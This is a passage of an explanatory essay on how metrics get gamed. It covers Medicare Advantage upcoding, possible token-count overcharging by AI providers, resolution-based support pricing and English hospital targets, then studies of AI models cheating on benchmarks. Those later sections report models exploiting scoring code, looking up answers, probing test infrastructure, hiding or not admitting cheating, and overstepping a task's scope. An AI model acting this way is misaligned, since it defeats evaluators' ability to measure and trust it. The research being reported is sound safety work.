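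These results come from a model, not from loan data. They assume that there is a single input that borrowers can inflate, that the form of the relationship between x and repayment is known, that the cost of inflating the input is unrelated to x, and that inflation does not itself predict repayment. The last assumption could fail in either direction, because borrowers who inflate their figures may be desperate and therefore worse risks, or well organised and therefore better ones.

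### Which forms have a culprit

Regressional error is nobody's fault, and looking for someone to blame is dangerous. Suppose a teacher scores 3 where target and noise each have a variance of 1. Even if she is honest, her expected score next year is 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. A fall from 3 to zero would look damning to a suspicious principal, but it is quite ordinary. The principal should compare the new score with the shrunken estimate of 1.5, and only a score well below that is a reason to ask questions.

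Extremal failures can also usually be addressed with a better estimate, made at the extreme that the old data don't cover, or with less ambitious selection. In causal failures, the regulator who mistook a correlate for a cause is at fault, if anyone is, and the remedy is an experiment. Both kinds of failure become a different problem when someone has steered the case to the extreme or manipulated the correlate for gain.

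The last form is adversarial, meaning that someone has acted on purpose. Even here, the lender whose borrowers all inflate the proxy by the same amount needs only a new intercept. Detection is worthwhile when some people game the proxy and others don't, or when some can game it more easily, because then no single correction is fair to everyone. If the people gaming it faked the proxy, an investigator can look for an altered record or an unexplained source of points. If, like the broker, they exploited the way someone else uses it, the investigator has to look beyond the individual records to the cases that were never submitted.

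## How metrics that set prices are manipulated

Sellers can inflate a number to get a higher price, much as the borrowers in Gamba and Hennessy's model inflated one to get a cheaper loan. It is often easier for sellers because the buyer relies on them to produce the number. US health insurers tell the government how ill their members are, and the government pays them more for sicker members. AI companies count the tokens they charge for, and some software vendors decide when a customer's problem counts as solved. The evidence of manipulation is strongest for insurers, whose reports federal auditors have compared with medical records for years. For token billing, the evidence so far is a demonstration that cheating would be profitable, and for billing by solved problems, it comes mostly from reading the vendors' terms.

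### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Original Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide, but members can instead join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government then pays the insurer a monthly sum per member, and the insurer pays for the care. If that sum were the same for everyone, insurers would profit most by attracting healthy members and avoiding ill ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, therefore pays more for members whose diagnoses are usually associated with greater use of care. CMS relies on the insurers to collect diagnosis codes from doctors and hospitals and submit them, according to an audit summary by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2024).

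CMS turns the codes into a *risk score*. Each member starts with a value for age and sex, and each group of serious conditions on file adds a fixed amount. CMS estimates these amounts from the costs of people in original Medicare and scales them so that an average person scores 1. It then multiplies the plan's base rate by the score. As an invented example, suppose the base rate is $1,000 a month and a 76-year-old man scores 0.5 for age and sex, 0.2 for diabetes and 0.3 for heart failure. His score is 1.0, so the insurer receives $1,000 a month. A further code for vascular disease, worth 0.3, would add $300 a month, or $3,600 a year, whether or not anyone treats him for it.

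The risk score is a proxy for the expected cost of a member's care. CMS is in much the same position as Gamba and Hennessy's lender. It estimates how much each diagnosis adds to the cost of care using data from original Medicare, where diagnoses have little effect on most payments to doctors. It then uses those estimates to set payments in Medicare Advantage, where plans can receive more money by recording more diagnoses.

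Insurers can raise scores without recording anything false. They send clinicians to members' homes for check-ups and have staff search old charts for conditions that nobody submitted. Both can be good medicine, since a nurse may notice something that a doctor missed. But a thorough search also finds mild cases. Suppose people with recorded vascular disease in original Medicare cost $3,600 a year more than others, because most of them were ill enough to see a doctor about it. If home visits find people whose vascular disease adds only $200 a year, CMS overpays by $3,400 a year for each of them, even though every code is accurate.

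The inspector general's office traced $7.5 billion in payments to diagnoses from home visits and related chart reviews, and 13 conditions accounted for three quarters of it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare Advantage plans received billions from Medicare for home visits*. An earlier Wall Street Journal investigation had estimated unnecessary payments at $50 billion and reported that many of the patients received no treatment for the diagnosed conditions. UnitedHealthcare and Humana, the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, rejected that analysis. The inspector general wanted CMS to restrict the use of such diagnoses and start auditing them. CMS disagreed, but said it would look into which conditions are prone to misuse.

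Other codes are wrong, often because they record a past illness as a current one. A man who had a stroke six years ago does not cost as much this year as a man in hospital with one. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2025) examined a Humana plan in Louisiana, looking only at diagnoses that auditors considered likely to be miscoded, such as acute stroke, heart attack and several cancers. Medical records did not support the code in 218 of 240 sampled cases, and many of the errors involved a patient's history of a condition, as Becker's reported in *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds*.

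Acute stroke is the clearest example of this pattern, because it almost always puts people in hospital. For a report in May 2026, the inspector general's office sampled 97 members who had an acute stroke code on a doctor's record but on no hospital record from the same year. All 97 codes were unsupported, and the office estimated potential net overpayments of $462 million for 2021 across the insurers concerned, according to LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M*. Neither this result nor the Louisiana one shows how often Medicare Advantage codes are wrong in general, because the auditors chose cases where they expected errors.

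The most extreme form of manipulation is inventing diagnoses. The Villages Health, a group of clinics in central Florida, agreed in August 2026 to a $542 million settlement. The Justice Department said the company had made up diagnosis codes for Medicare Advantage patients from 2020 to 2024, as Parduhn (2026) reported in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*. Humana bought the company in 2025, after that period. The case also shows that clinics, like insurers, can have a reason to inflate the codes, since their doctors write them and the clinics' income may depend on them.

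### The September 2026 audits

In September 2026 the inspector general's office published audits of two more plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. Its auditors concluded that the two had together overcharged the government by almost $180 million in 2020 and 2021 by exaggerating how ill their members were (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than a patient's condition warrants. HumanaChoice accounted for $131 million of the total (Chastain, 2026, *HHS OIG*) and UnitedHealthcare for at least $46.9 million (Cathell, 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*).

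Humana had objected to this kind of audit earlier, when the inspector general's office examined the 2015 payments to its subsidiary CarePlus. The auditors found $641,467 in net overpayments in a sample of 200 members and estimated $117 million for the whole plan. In *OIG*, Becker's quoted a Humana spokesperson, who objected that the auditors held the plan to a different documentation standard from the one the government uses to set payments, that projecting the result onto the whole plan magnified that error, and that the auditors applied a rule that did not exist in 2015.

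The second objection depends on the first. Projecting from a fair random sample scales up any existing bias, though it doesn't create one. Each dollar found in the sample became about $182 in the CarePlus audit's estimate and about $19 in the Louisiana audit's, where $553,049 became at least $10.5 million. At these multiples, a small disagreement about what counts as an error is worth a lot of money. The dispute has been in court for years and was still there at the end of 2025, according to the law firm WilmerHale's note to clients, *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025).

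### What counts as an overpayment

Humana's point about documentation has some merit, because CMS sets the payment for each diagnosis code using original Medicare's records, which also contain mistakes. Suppose that heart failure adds $5,000 a year to a patient's costs, but that 20 of every 100 heart failure codes in original Medicare belong to people who don't have it and cost nothing extra. The average code will then be associated with $4,000 of extra cost, so CMS will pay $4,000 per code.

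| For 100 heart failure codes | Plan with 20 wrong codes | Plan with 40 wrong codes |
|---|---|---|
| CMS pays | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Real patients cost | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| True overpayment | none | $100,000 |
| Overpayment by chart audit | $80,000 | $160,000 |

If a plan makes as many mistakes as original Medicare, it is paid exactly what its patients cost, but an auditor who rejects every unsupported code will still demand $80,000 back. If the plan makes twice as many mistakes, the auditor is right that CMS overpaid but overstates the amount. The KFF Health News article *Audits Hidden Until Now Reveal Millions in Medicare Advantage Overcharges* reports that UnitedHealthcare has made a similar argument, saying auditors should compare Medicare Advantage with original Medicare to get a "complete picture" of overpayments. This argument justifies reducing the auditors' figure, but would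 justify discarding it only if plans made no more mistakes than original Medicare.

*Upcoding* (2020), by the economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton, tests whether private Medicare plans code more intensively than traditional Medicare. It tracks the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, in either kind of coverage, as the private plans' share grows. Comparing the two groups' scores directly would not work, because people who join private plans may differ in health from those who don't. When people switch coverage, the health of the county's Medicare population doesn't change, so its average score should rise only if private plans code more intensively. Suppose the true average is 1 and private plans add 6% to their members' scores. The county average is then 1.012 with a fifth of members in private plans and 1.024 with two fifths.

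Geruso and Layton estimated that members of private plans get risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would get in original Medicare. The method assumes that the private share did not grow fastest in counties where health was getting worse for other reasons, and the data are more than ten years old. Still, the comparison that UnitedHealthcare asks for does not clear the industry. The estimate cannot separate false codes from true ones that doctors in original Medicare would not have recorded. Only the false codes are an offence, although both kinds cost the government the same.

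US law already requires CMS to cut all Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset heavier coding. A 5.9% cut would almost cancel 6% inflation (1.06 × 0.941 ≈ 1.00), but scores inflated by 16% would still be about 9% too high. The larger problem is that plans inflate scores by different amounts, so no single cut is right for all of them. A plan that codes the same way as original Medicare loses 5.9% of its payment, which gives it a reason to start searching charts for more diagnoses, as its competitors do.

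Some evidence favours the insurers. In the CMS audits that KFF Health News obtained, eight UnitedHealthcare plans had been overpaid and seven underpaid. That split looks more like honest error than gaming. But these counts don't show the amounts involved, and the same records included 11 audits of Humana plans that found overpayments.

UnitedHealth, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, also said in July 2026 that an external review had found that medical records supported almost 97% of the diagnoses from its home visits (Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). The review was part of an audit programme the company started shortly after disclosing that it was cooperating with civil and criminal requests from the Justice Department. The consulting firm FTI could not at first validate 17 diagnoses from the home-visit record alone. UnitedHealth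 then searched those patients' wider care history for support, and FTI accepted 12 of the 17 on a second pass (Becker's, *UnitedHealth*). Looking further is reasonable when one record is incomplete, but rechecking only the failures can raise the pass rate but never lower it, and here the measured party supplied the extra evidence.

Even if the 97% figure were fair, it would not resolve most of the dispute. The review established that the records supported the diagnoses. CMS pays for a diagnosis because it expects the patient to cost more, but a well-documented mild condition passes the review without raising costs. Chart audits have the same proxy gap, so federal auditors who look for unsupported codes will not find the $3,400 overpayment on an accurate code.

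The other common way to measure overpayment is to estimate what the same members would have cost in original Medicare. The most-cited estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the estimate before an industry audience in September 2026. Chart audits miss diagnoses that are true but cost little to treat, so they usually measure the cost of gaming too narrowly. A spending comparison catches these diagnoses, but it may be too broad because it also picks up differences unrelated to coding. For example, if people who dislike going to the doctor tend to choose private plans, they will cost less than their scores predict, and the government will overpay for them even if every insurer codes perfectly.

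### Tokens that only the seller can count

Companies that run large language models on their own hardware usually charge by the *token*. A token is a piece of text that a model reads or writes, such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Most developers build the list of possible tokens with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, merges the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several.

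The method keeps the small pieces on the list after building larger ones from them, so the same text can usually be assembled in many ways. A model writes by choosing one token after another, and software joins the tokens into the text the customer reads. Two different sequences of tokens can therefore look identical to the customer.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a hypothetical customer who asks a model where a machine-learning conference will next be held. The model answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma, and "Morocco" with the space before it. The provider could claim seven tokens by splitting the last one into a space, "Mor", "oc" and "co", and so charge 75% more for the same answer.

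*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a companion paper by Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), works out the incentive. The provider's profit on an answer is

profit = price × tokens reported − cost × tokens generated − cost of devising the false report

A provider charges for the tokens it reports, but its running costs, mainly electricity, depend on the tokens the model generates. Suppose a million customers each get the Tangier answer, which the model generates as four tokens and a dishonest provider reports as seven. If the price is $10 per million tokens and the running cost is $6 per million, an honest provider takes in $40, spends $24 and keeps $16. A dishonest provider takes in $70 and also spends $24, so it keeps $46 if the false report costs nothing to devise. The false report therefore raises the customers' total bill by 75% and nearly triples the provider's profit.

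In the effort-and-gaming model, relabeling tokens is a case where k is close to zero. An insurer has to pay a nurse to visit someone's home, but a provider can relabel tokens almost for free. The customer has nothing to notice either, because the value of an answer lies in its text.

Customers could ask for more information, such as the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. Many providers already have the model choose only among the most likely next tokens. If a bill contained a token outside that set, the customer could prove that the reported split of the text into tokens was false. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that this disclosure makes cheating harder, because there is probably no efficient method for finding the longest split that still looks plausible.

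A provider that charges by the token can overcharge by reporting a longer split of the text into tokens, even if it is not the longest possible. Researchers wrote a fast search procedure that looks for longer splits that would pass the plausibility check, and tested it on open Llama, Gemma and Ministral models with real users' prompts from a chatbot comparison site. In many cases the gain was significant, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the search. The researchers conclude that the incentive to overcharge remains under this form of disclosure, and they propose charging by the character to remove it.

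Providers therefore have a motive and a workable method for overcharging, but this evidence does not document any company doing so. A provider might be deterred because staff would have to write the code and keep quiet about it, and because an outsider who knows the model's probabilities could detect the pattern statistically from a modest number of answers. Large customers also compare suppliers by what a finished job costs, so a padded bill looks like a high price. None of these deterrents protects a small customer whose provider keeps its model secret.

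Besides reporting false splits, providers might inflate a token bill by adding tokens to a model's hidden reasoning, the working-out that customers pay for but often cannot read, or by charging for an expensive model while running a cheaper one. Artola Velasco and colleagues mention research on both practices. Padding hidden reasoning seems the more worrying of the two, because customers can run a tokenizer over a visible answer and question a much higher bill, but they cannot recount text they have never seen. A provider can also report tokens honestly and still profit from letting its model write more than the customer wants. At the prices above, each extra million tokens the model actually writes adds $4 of profit.

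### When a silent customer counts as satisfied

Charging for results seems to avoid the weaknesses of token-based pricing, because a customer who pays only for solved problems should not care how many tokens were used. Several vendors of AI support agents, which answer customers' questions by chat or email, have moved toward this pricing. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, a newsletter analysis that draws on company documents and independent price comparisons, examines what three of them charge for.

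| Product | What the vendor bills for | Price | A customer who stops replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk AI agents | a case resolved without a human | about $2, or $1.50 with a volume commitment | counts as resolved after up to 72 hours, if an AI review agrees |
| HubSpot Customer Agent | a conversation resolved without a human | $0.50 | counts as resolved after up to 72 hours |
| Salesforce Agentforce, by conversation | a session of 24 hours, whatever the result | $2 | makes no difference |
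| Salesforce Agentforce, by action | each step the agent takes | about $0.10 | makes no difference |

Zendesk's terms, in force since April 2026, are the most elaborate. A customer signals success by saying that the answer helped or by accepting a suggested help article. Without either signal, the customer's silence can count as success after 72 hours for email and web forms, and possibly much sooner in some chat channels. A separate AI model then reads the transcript before Zendesk records a resolution.

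The Pricing Conundrum describes a hypothetical online furniture shop where one customer gets an answer and leaves, while another gives up and buys from a competitor. Both go silent, so silence doesn't show whether a customer was helped. Waiting longer would only catch people who come back to complain, since someone who has given up will be just as quiet after a week. The transcript helps when the agent's answer was plainly useless, but not when a wrong answer was polite and plausible.

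Suppose a shop pays $2 per resolution and has 100 conversations, of which 15 go to a human, 35 end with the customer confirming the answer, and 50 end in silence. If the review passes all 50 silent conversations, the shop pays $170 for 85 resolutions. If 40 of the silent customers got what they needed, 75 cases were solved, at about $2.27 each. Now suppose the agent gets worse, and only 20 of the silent customers got what they needed. The shop still pays $170, but for 55 solved cases, at about $3.09 each. The shop chose this kind of contract so that it would pay less when the agent failed, but it pays the same amount when the customers the agent fails stay silent.

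In April 2026, HubSpot also cut its price for support conversations. It used to charge $1 for every conversation its agent handled and now charges $0.50 for each one resolved, so a customer with the same conversations pays at most half as much. For its sales agent, however, HubSpot charges $1 for each potential buyer the agent recommends contacting, and the agent itself decides who qualifies. Suppose it recommends 1,000 people and 20 of them buy, which costs the customer $50 in fees per buyer. If HubSpot loosened the standard so that the agent recommended 2,000 people and 24 bought, its fees would double and the customer would pay about $83 per buyer.

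Salesforce does not bill for resolutions under any of these plans. At $2 per conversation, an agent that solves half of its cases costs $4 per solved case. A conversation is a 24-hour session, so a customer who returns two days later with the same problem presumably starts a second one, and Salesforce could earn more from failing to solve a problem than from solving it. Charging per action tracks the work more closely, and costs less than $2 for any conversation that takes fewer than 20 actions, but Salesforce earns more when an agent takes unnecessary actions. Salesforce also sells a licence at $125 per user per month. This gives the vendor no count to inflate, but the price is unrelated to results.

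The vendors have honest reasons for these rules. Few people answer a survey after a support chat, so a vendor that charged only for confirmed successes would go unpaid for much of its good work. A vendor can increase its billable resolutions by building a better agent, which is what the buyer wants, but it can also do so by making human support hard to find, because a handoff to a human cancels the charge. The vendor also runs the AI model that decides whether a silent customer counts as a resolution, so it could make that model more lenient. The Pricing Conundrum bases its argument on the vendors' terms and an invented shop. It presents no evidence that any vendor has done either of these things, and it does not estimate what misreading silence as success has cost buyers.

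Baker's distinction between risk and distortion fits the choice buyers face between paying per conversation and paying per resolution. Conversations are easy to count but are a poor measure of whether anyone got help. Resolutions are closer to what the buyer wants, but counting them requires judging whether the problem was solved, and the seller's software currently makes that judgment.

### Reporting a number and defining it

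In all three markets the seller controls the quantity on the bill, but in two different ways. Insurers and token sellers *report* it. Whether a man had a stroke this year and how many tokens a model produced are matters of fact, so someone with access to the hospital's records or the provider's servers could contradict a false report. Signed token counts, for example, would make it much harder to bill for a false split.

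Support vendors define the quantity they bill for. If a contract counts a case as resolved after 72 hours of silence and a passing grade from the vendor's model, the vendor can send an accurate invoice that still charges for customers who left in disgust. An auditor who checks the invoice against the logs will find no error. The buyer has to renegotiate the definition or compare the billed resolutions with something the vendor doesn't control, such as whether those customers ordered again.

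Some of the diagnosis codes that Medicare Advantage insurers report are false. The government's payment rule also pays for a mild case as if it were an average one, so an insurer that follows the rule and reports accurately can still collect the difference. The presence of both problems may be why the argument about the program never seems to end.

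## How performance ratings are manipulated

People manipulate performance ratings in much the same ways as prices, although a good rating brings standing, promotion or survival rather than a payment per unit. In one well-documented case, the government set numerical targets for English health service hospitals in the 2000s and backed them with what Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call an element of terror.

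### Waiting times in English hospitals

One target concerned waits in emergency departments. Official figures showed that departments saw 90% of patients in under four hours, but only 69% of patients reported a wait that short when researchers asked them. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) cite both figures from Bevan and Hood's study in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*.

Gaming may not explain all 210. Patients misremember, and those who waited longest may be more likely to answer a survey. Patients may also count their wait from when they reach the hospital gates, while the hospital counts it only from the front desk. Still, hospitals stood to gain from the target and patients did not, so the survey is probably the better guide to how long people waited.

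Bevan and Hood also found that, to meet the target, some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in queues of ambulances, put stretchers in hallways and called them beds, and cancelled scheduled operations so that the staff could work in the emergency department. The cancelled operations would not show up as a problem in either figure, because the extra staff really did shorten emergency waits. The cancellations harmed people waiting for surgery, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict when a reward covers only one of several tasks.

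The targets also did some good. Waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily", according to Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research. But it is hard to tell how much of a reported success is real. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the BMJ, lists four situations that look identical from outside when a hospital reports that it has met its targets, and all is well in only one of them. The article counts waiting times among the "dials", its name for the more dependable measures, so the 21-point gap arose on one of the better measures. It puts mortality figures in a larger group that raises many false alarms and misses real problems, and says that no usable data exist for most of the clinical quality of care.

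### Easier cases, new definitions and altered records

Bevan and Hood compare the English regime with Soviet production targets, which produced three known distortions. Factories neglected whatever the plan did not measure, and they kept their results close to the required level. Because a large surplus would raise next year's target, they also held output down, which is not how people usually picture gaming. A wise director fulfilled the plan "105%, but never 125%".

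The methods that do raise a rating mostly come down to choosing easier cases, redefining what counts, or altering the records.

*Choosing easier cases* can improve a rating without falsifying any records. Suppose a hospital rates surgeons by the share of their patients who die. A surgeon operates on 80 routine patients, each with a 1% risk of death, and 20 frail ones, each with a 10% risk. She can expect 2.8 deaths per 100 operations. If she turns the frail patients away, her expected rate falls to 1%, though her skill hasn't changed. A four-hour limit on waiting times creates a similar temptation. A doctor with time for one more patient can improve the hospital's figure by choosing someone who has waited three hours and fifty minutes over someone who has waited five hours, because the five-hour patient already counts as a failure.

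*Redefining what counts* means changing the meaning of a word in the rule. A hospital can call a stretcher in a hallway a bed and count the patient on it as having a bed. It can also treat a patient waiting in an ambulance outside as not yet arrived, so that the four hours do not begin. The software vendors who count a silent customer as a solved case rely on the same kind of definition, but they state it openly in the contract.

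*Altering records* is fraud. Thomas and Uminsky mention teachers and principals who changed pupils' test scores in Georgia, Indiana, Massachusetts and several other US states after education policy began to rate teachers mainly by those scores. This harms honest colleagues as well as the people who rely on the rating. Suppose a class has a true average of 60 and its teacher alters the scores so that the recorded average is 75. If the next teacher raises the true average to 66, the recorded average still falls by nine points. Thomas and Uminsky note that schools may penalize or even fire a teacher whose class appears to decline like this.

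A patient survey can reveal redefined waiting times and altered records, because patients know how long they waited. It would miss the surgeon who declines to operate, because nobody surveys patients who did not have the operation.

### Who games an AI benchmark

AI models get their ratings from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that is usually automatic. Developers put the scores in launch announcements, and companies use them to choose products. The developer can game a benchmark before or after the test, and the model can game it during the test.

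A developer can train a model on the test items, either on purpose or by collecting web pages that happen to contain them. The model then scores higher on those items without improving on new ones. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites research on two older programming benchmarks in which models did better on the items most similar to their training data than on the least similar. The gap ranged from 32% to 62.5%. Part of it may exist because problems that appear often on the web are also easier, but a gap this large makes the headline score hard to interpret.

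A developer can also report selectively, publishing accurate results but only the favorable ones. Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good, and the measured difference between them on each benchmark varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer runs ten such benchmarks and announces only the best result, it can expect to announce a lead of about 3 points.

Launch materials increasingly include benchmarks that nobody outside the company can see. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported that the model scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. As Ganhotra points out, the announcement included no results for other companies' models and didn't describe how OpenAI had built or checked the test. Keeping a test private protects it from leaking, but it also leaves the company in control of the test used to rate its own models.

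A model can also game a test itself, by finding a way to get a passing score without doing the task. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it appears in leading models without any overfitting, meaning that a model can do it even on a test that its training never fitted it to. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, had already reported that models exploited faults in scoring code, although they showed that they understood what users wanted and disowned such strategies when asked.

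The right remedy depends on how the score was inflated. Using new questions keeps a model from benefiting from memorized answers, but a model that can access the scoring software may cheat on new questions just as easily. Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up answers during the test, but not from using answers it learned in training.

### How often models cheat during tests

Three sets of measurements from 2026 quantify this. One comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, which tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In each task, the model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a short hidden code, following rules that limit how it can do so. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The label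 does not imply an intent to deceive. A language model monitor read the record of each run and marked attempts to cheat.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the analysis attempted to cheat. Over 475 runs each, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, chance alone can move a rate of this size by about three points either way. The highest and lowest models therefore probably do differ, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

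These rates count attempts to cheat and do not measure how far any score was wrong. AISI staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and the institute knows of no cheating that has affected the published results. The rates are lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. Asking the models would not have made up for those misses, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

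A larger audit by the security company Dreadnode, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), measured how cheating affected scores. It tested 22 models from seven developers, all with web access, on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions: one that didn't mention cheating, one that told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The researchers checked all 1,518 runs using a language model, a pattern search and human review, and dropped 23 runs in which one model had barely tried.

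| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes | Passes that involved cheating | Puzzles solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Rule against cheating | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Rule, list and threat | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The audit's best-known figure, 37.1%, comes from the runs with no rule. Across all three sets of instructions, 119 of 599 passes (about 20%) involved cheating.

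Cheating can distort rankings as well as inflate scores. With no rule, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, so a leaderboard would show a three-way tie. They had solved 15, 11 and 8 of those puzzles, respectively, without cheating.

But the number of clean solves can understate a model's ability, because a model may cheat on puzzles it could have solved. Claude Opus 4.8 evidently did this on many puzzles when it had no rule against cheating, since it solved 20 puzzles, all cleanly, once it had one. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the average pass rate and the average clean rate to cheating, and describe some scores as inflated up to five times. This correctly describes how the models got their passes, but exaggerates how far the scores overstate what the models can do. Excluding the model with the failed run, the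 average pass rate was about 42% with no rule, and the same models solved 36% cleanly when told not to cheat. By that comparison, the scores were about 6 points too high. This estimate is rough, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per set of instructions, and the researchers calculate that a model's total can move by about four puzzles through luck.

The third source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. It covers ordinary office and programming work as well as misuse, and one of its benchmarks records the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates for the 20 models tested range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public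 tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Why the rates differ so much

Published estimates of how often AI models cheat vary widely. Two earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs, a tenth or less of what Kouremetis and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Even for the three models covered by both the UK tests and the Dreadnode audit, the figures are far apart.

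| Model | UK cyber tests | Cybench, no rule | Cybench, rule | Cybench, rule, list and threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

Instructions explain much of the spread in cheating rates. GPT-5.4's rate on the same puzzles fell from 56.5% to 8.7% as the wording got stricter. The effect varies by model, so a prompt that works on one may do little for another. Strict wording also changed the kind of cheating. The number of runs in which models looked up published answers fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which they probed the test's infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs under the strictest wording, a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

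Definitions matter nearly as much. The earlier audit that found 3.4% looked only at successful runs, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues also counted failed attempts and searches that showed an intent to find the answer. Their broadest figure, 33%, is open to objection because the models had a search tool, no rule told them not to use it on the puzzle, and a human consultant with the same job might well look for a published solution. It is best read as the share of runs in which a pass would be poor evidence of skill. The 8.5% under the strictest wording is much harder to excuse. Gray Swan uses another definition, which includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one of its scenarios, an agent told to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

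Tasks differ in how much room they leave for shortcuts and how hard they are to solve honestly. Kouremetis and colleagues report that METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in more than 30% on its research engineering tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, and rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% to 13.9%. In an extreme case, AISI misconfigured a task so that it had no honest solution, and the model under test looked for another way so persistently that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

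A cheating rate is not very informative without its task and instructions, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the model attempted to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one METR task set. In the Dreadnode audit, its rate was 30.4% with no rule and 4.3% with the most strictly worded rule.

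A low cheating rate may also mean that a model is weak. In the Dreadnode runs that had no rule, DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never cheated, and it passed none of the 23 puzzles.

### The newest models

The remaining source of variation is *model generation*, and newer models mostly cheat less. Gray Swan's tracker allows a fair comparison because it runs old and new models on the same test. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, is entirely below the older model's rate. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the Flash model may not be a like-for-like predecessor. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Four models with publicly available weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of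 50.9%.

AISI attributes the differences in how often models cheat largely to how developers train them. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats. If AISI is right, some models cheat less because their developers have done work that others have not. Training can also make cheating more likely. Kouremetis and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for high-scoring behaviour, made models more sensitive to what a grader prefers than to what the user or developer intends.

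Progress on one measure has not carried over to all of them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had, in entirely simulated scenarios with the developer's cyber safeguards switched off. Every rate also counts only detected cheating, so a fall from 14% to 4% could come from a model that cheats less or from one that hides it better. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it less likely that developers trained on its scenarios, but it cannot show whether a model cheats less or hides it better.

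### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

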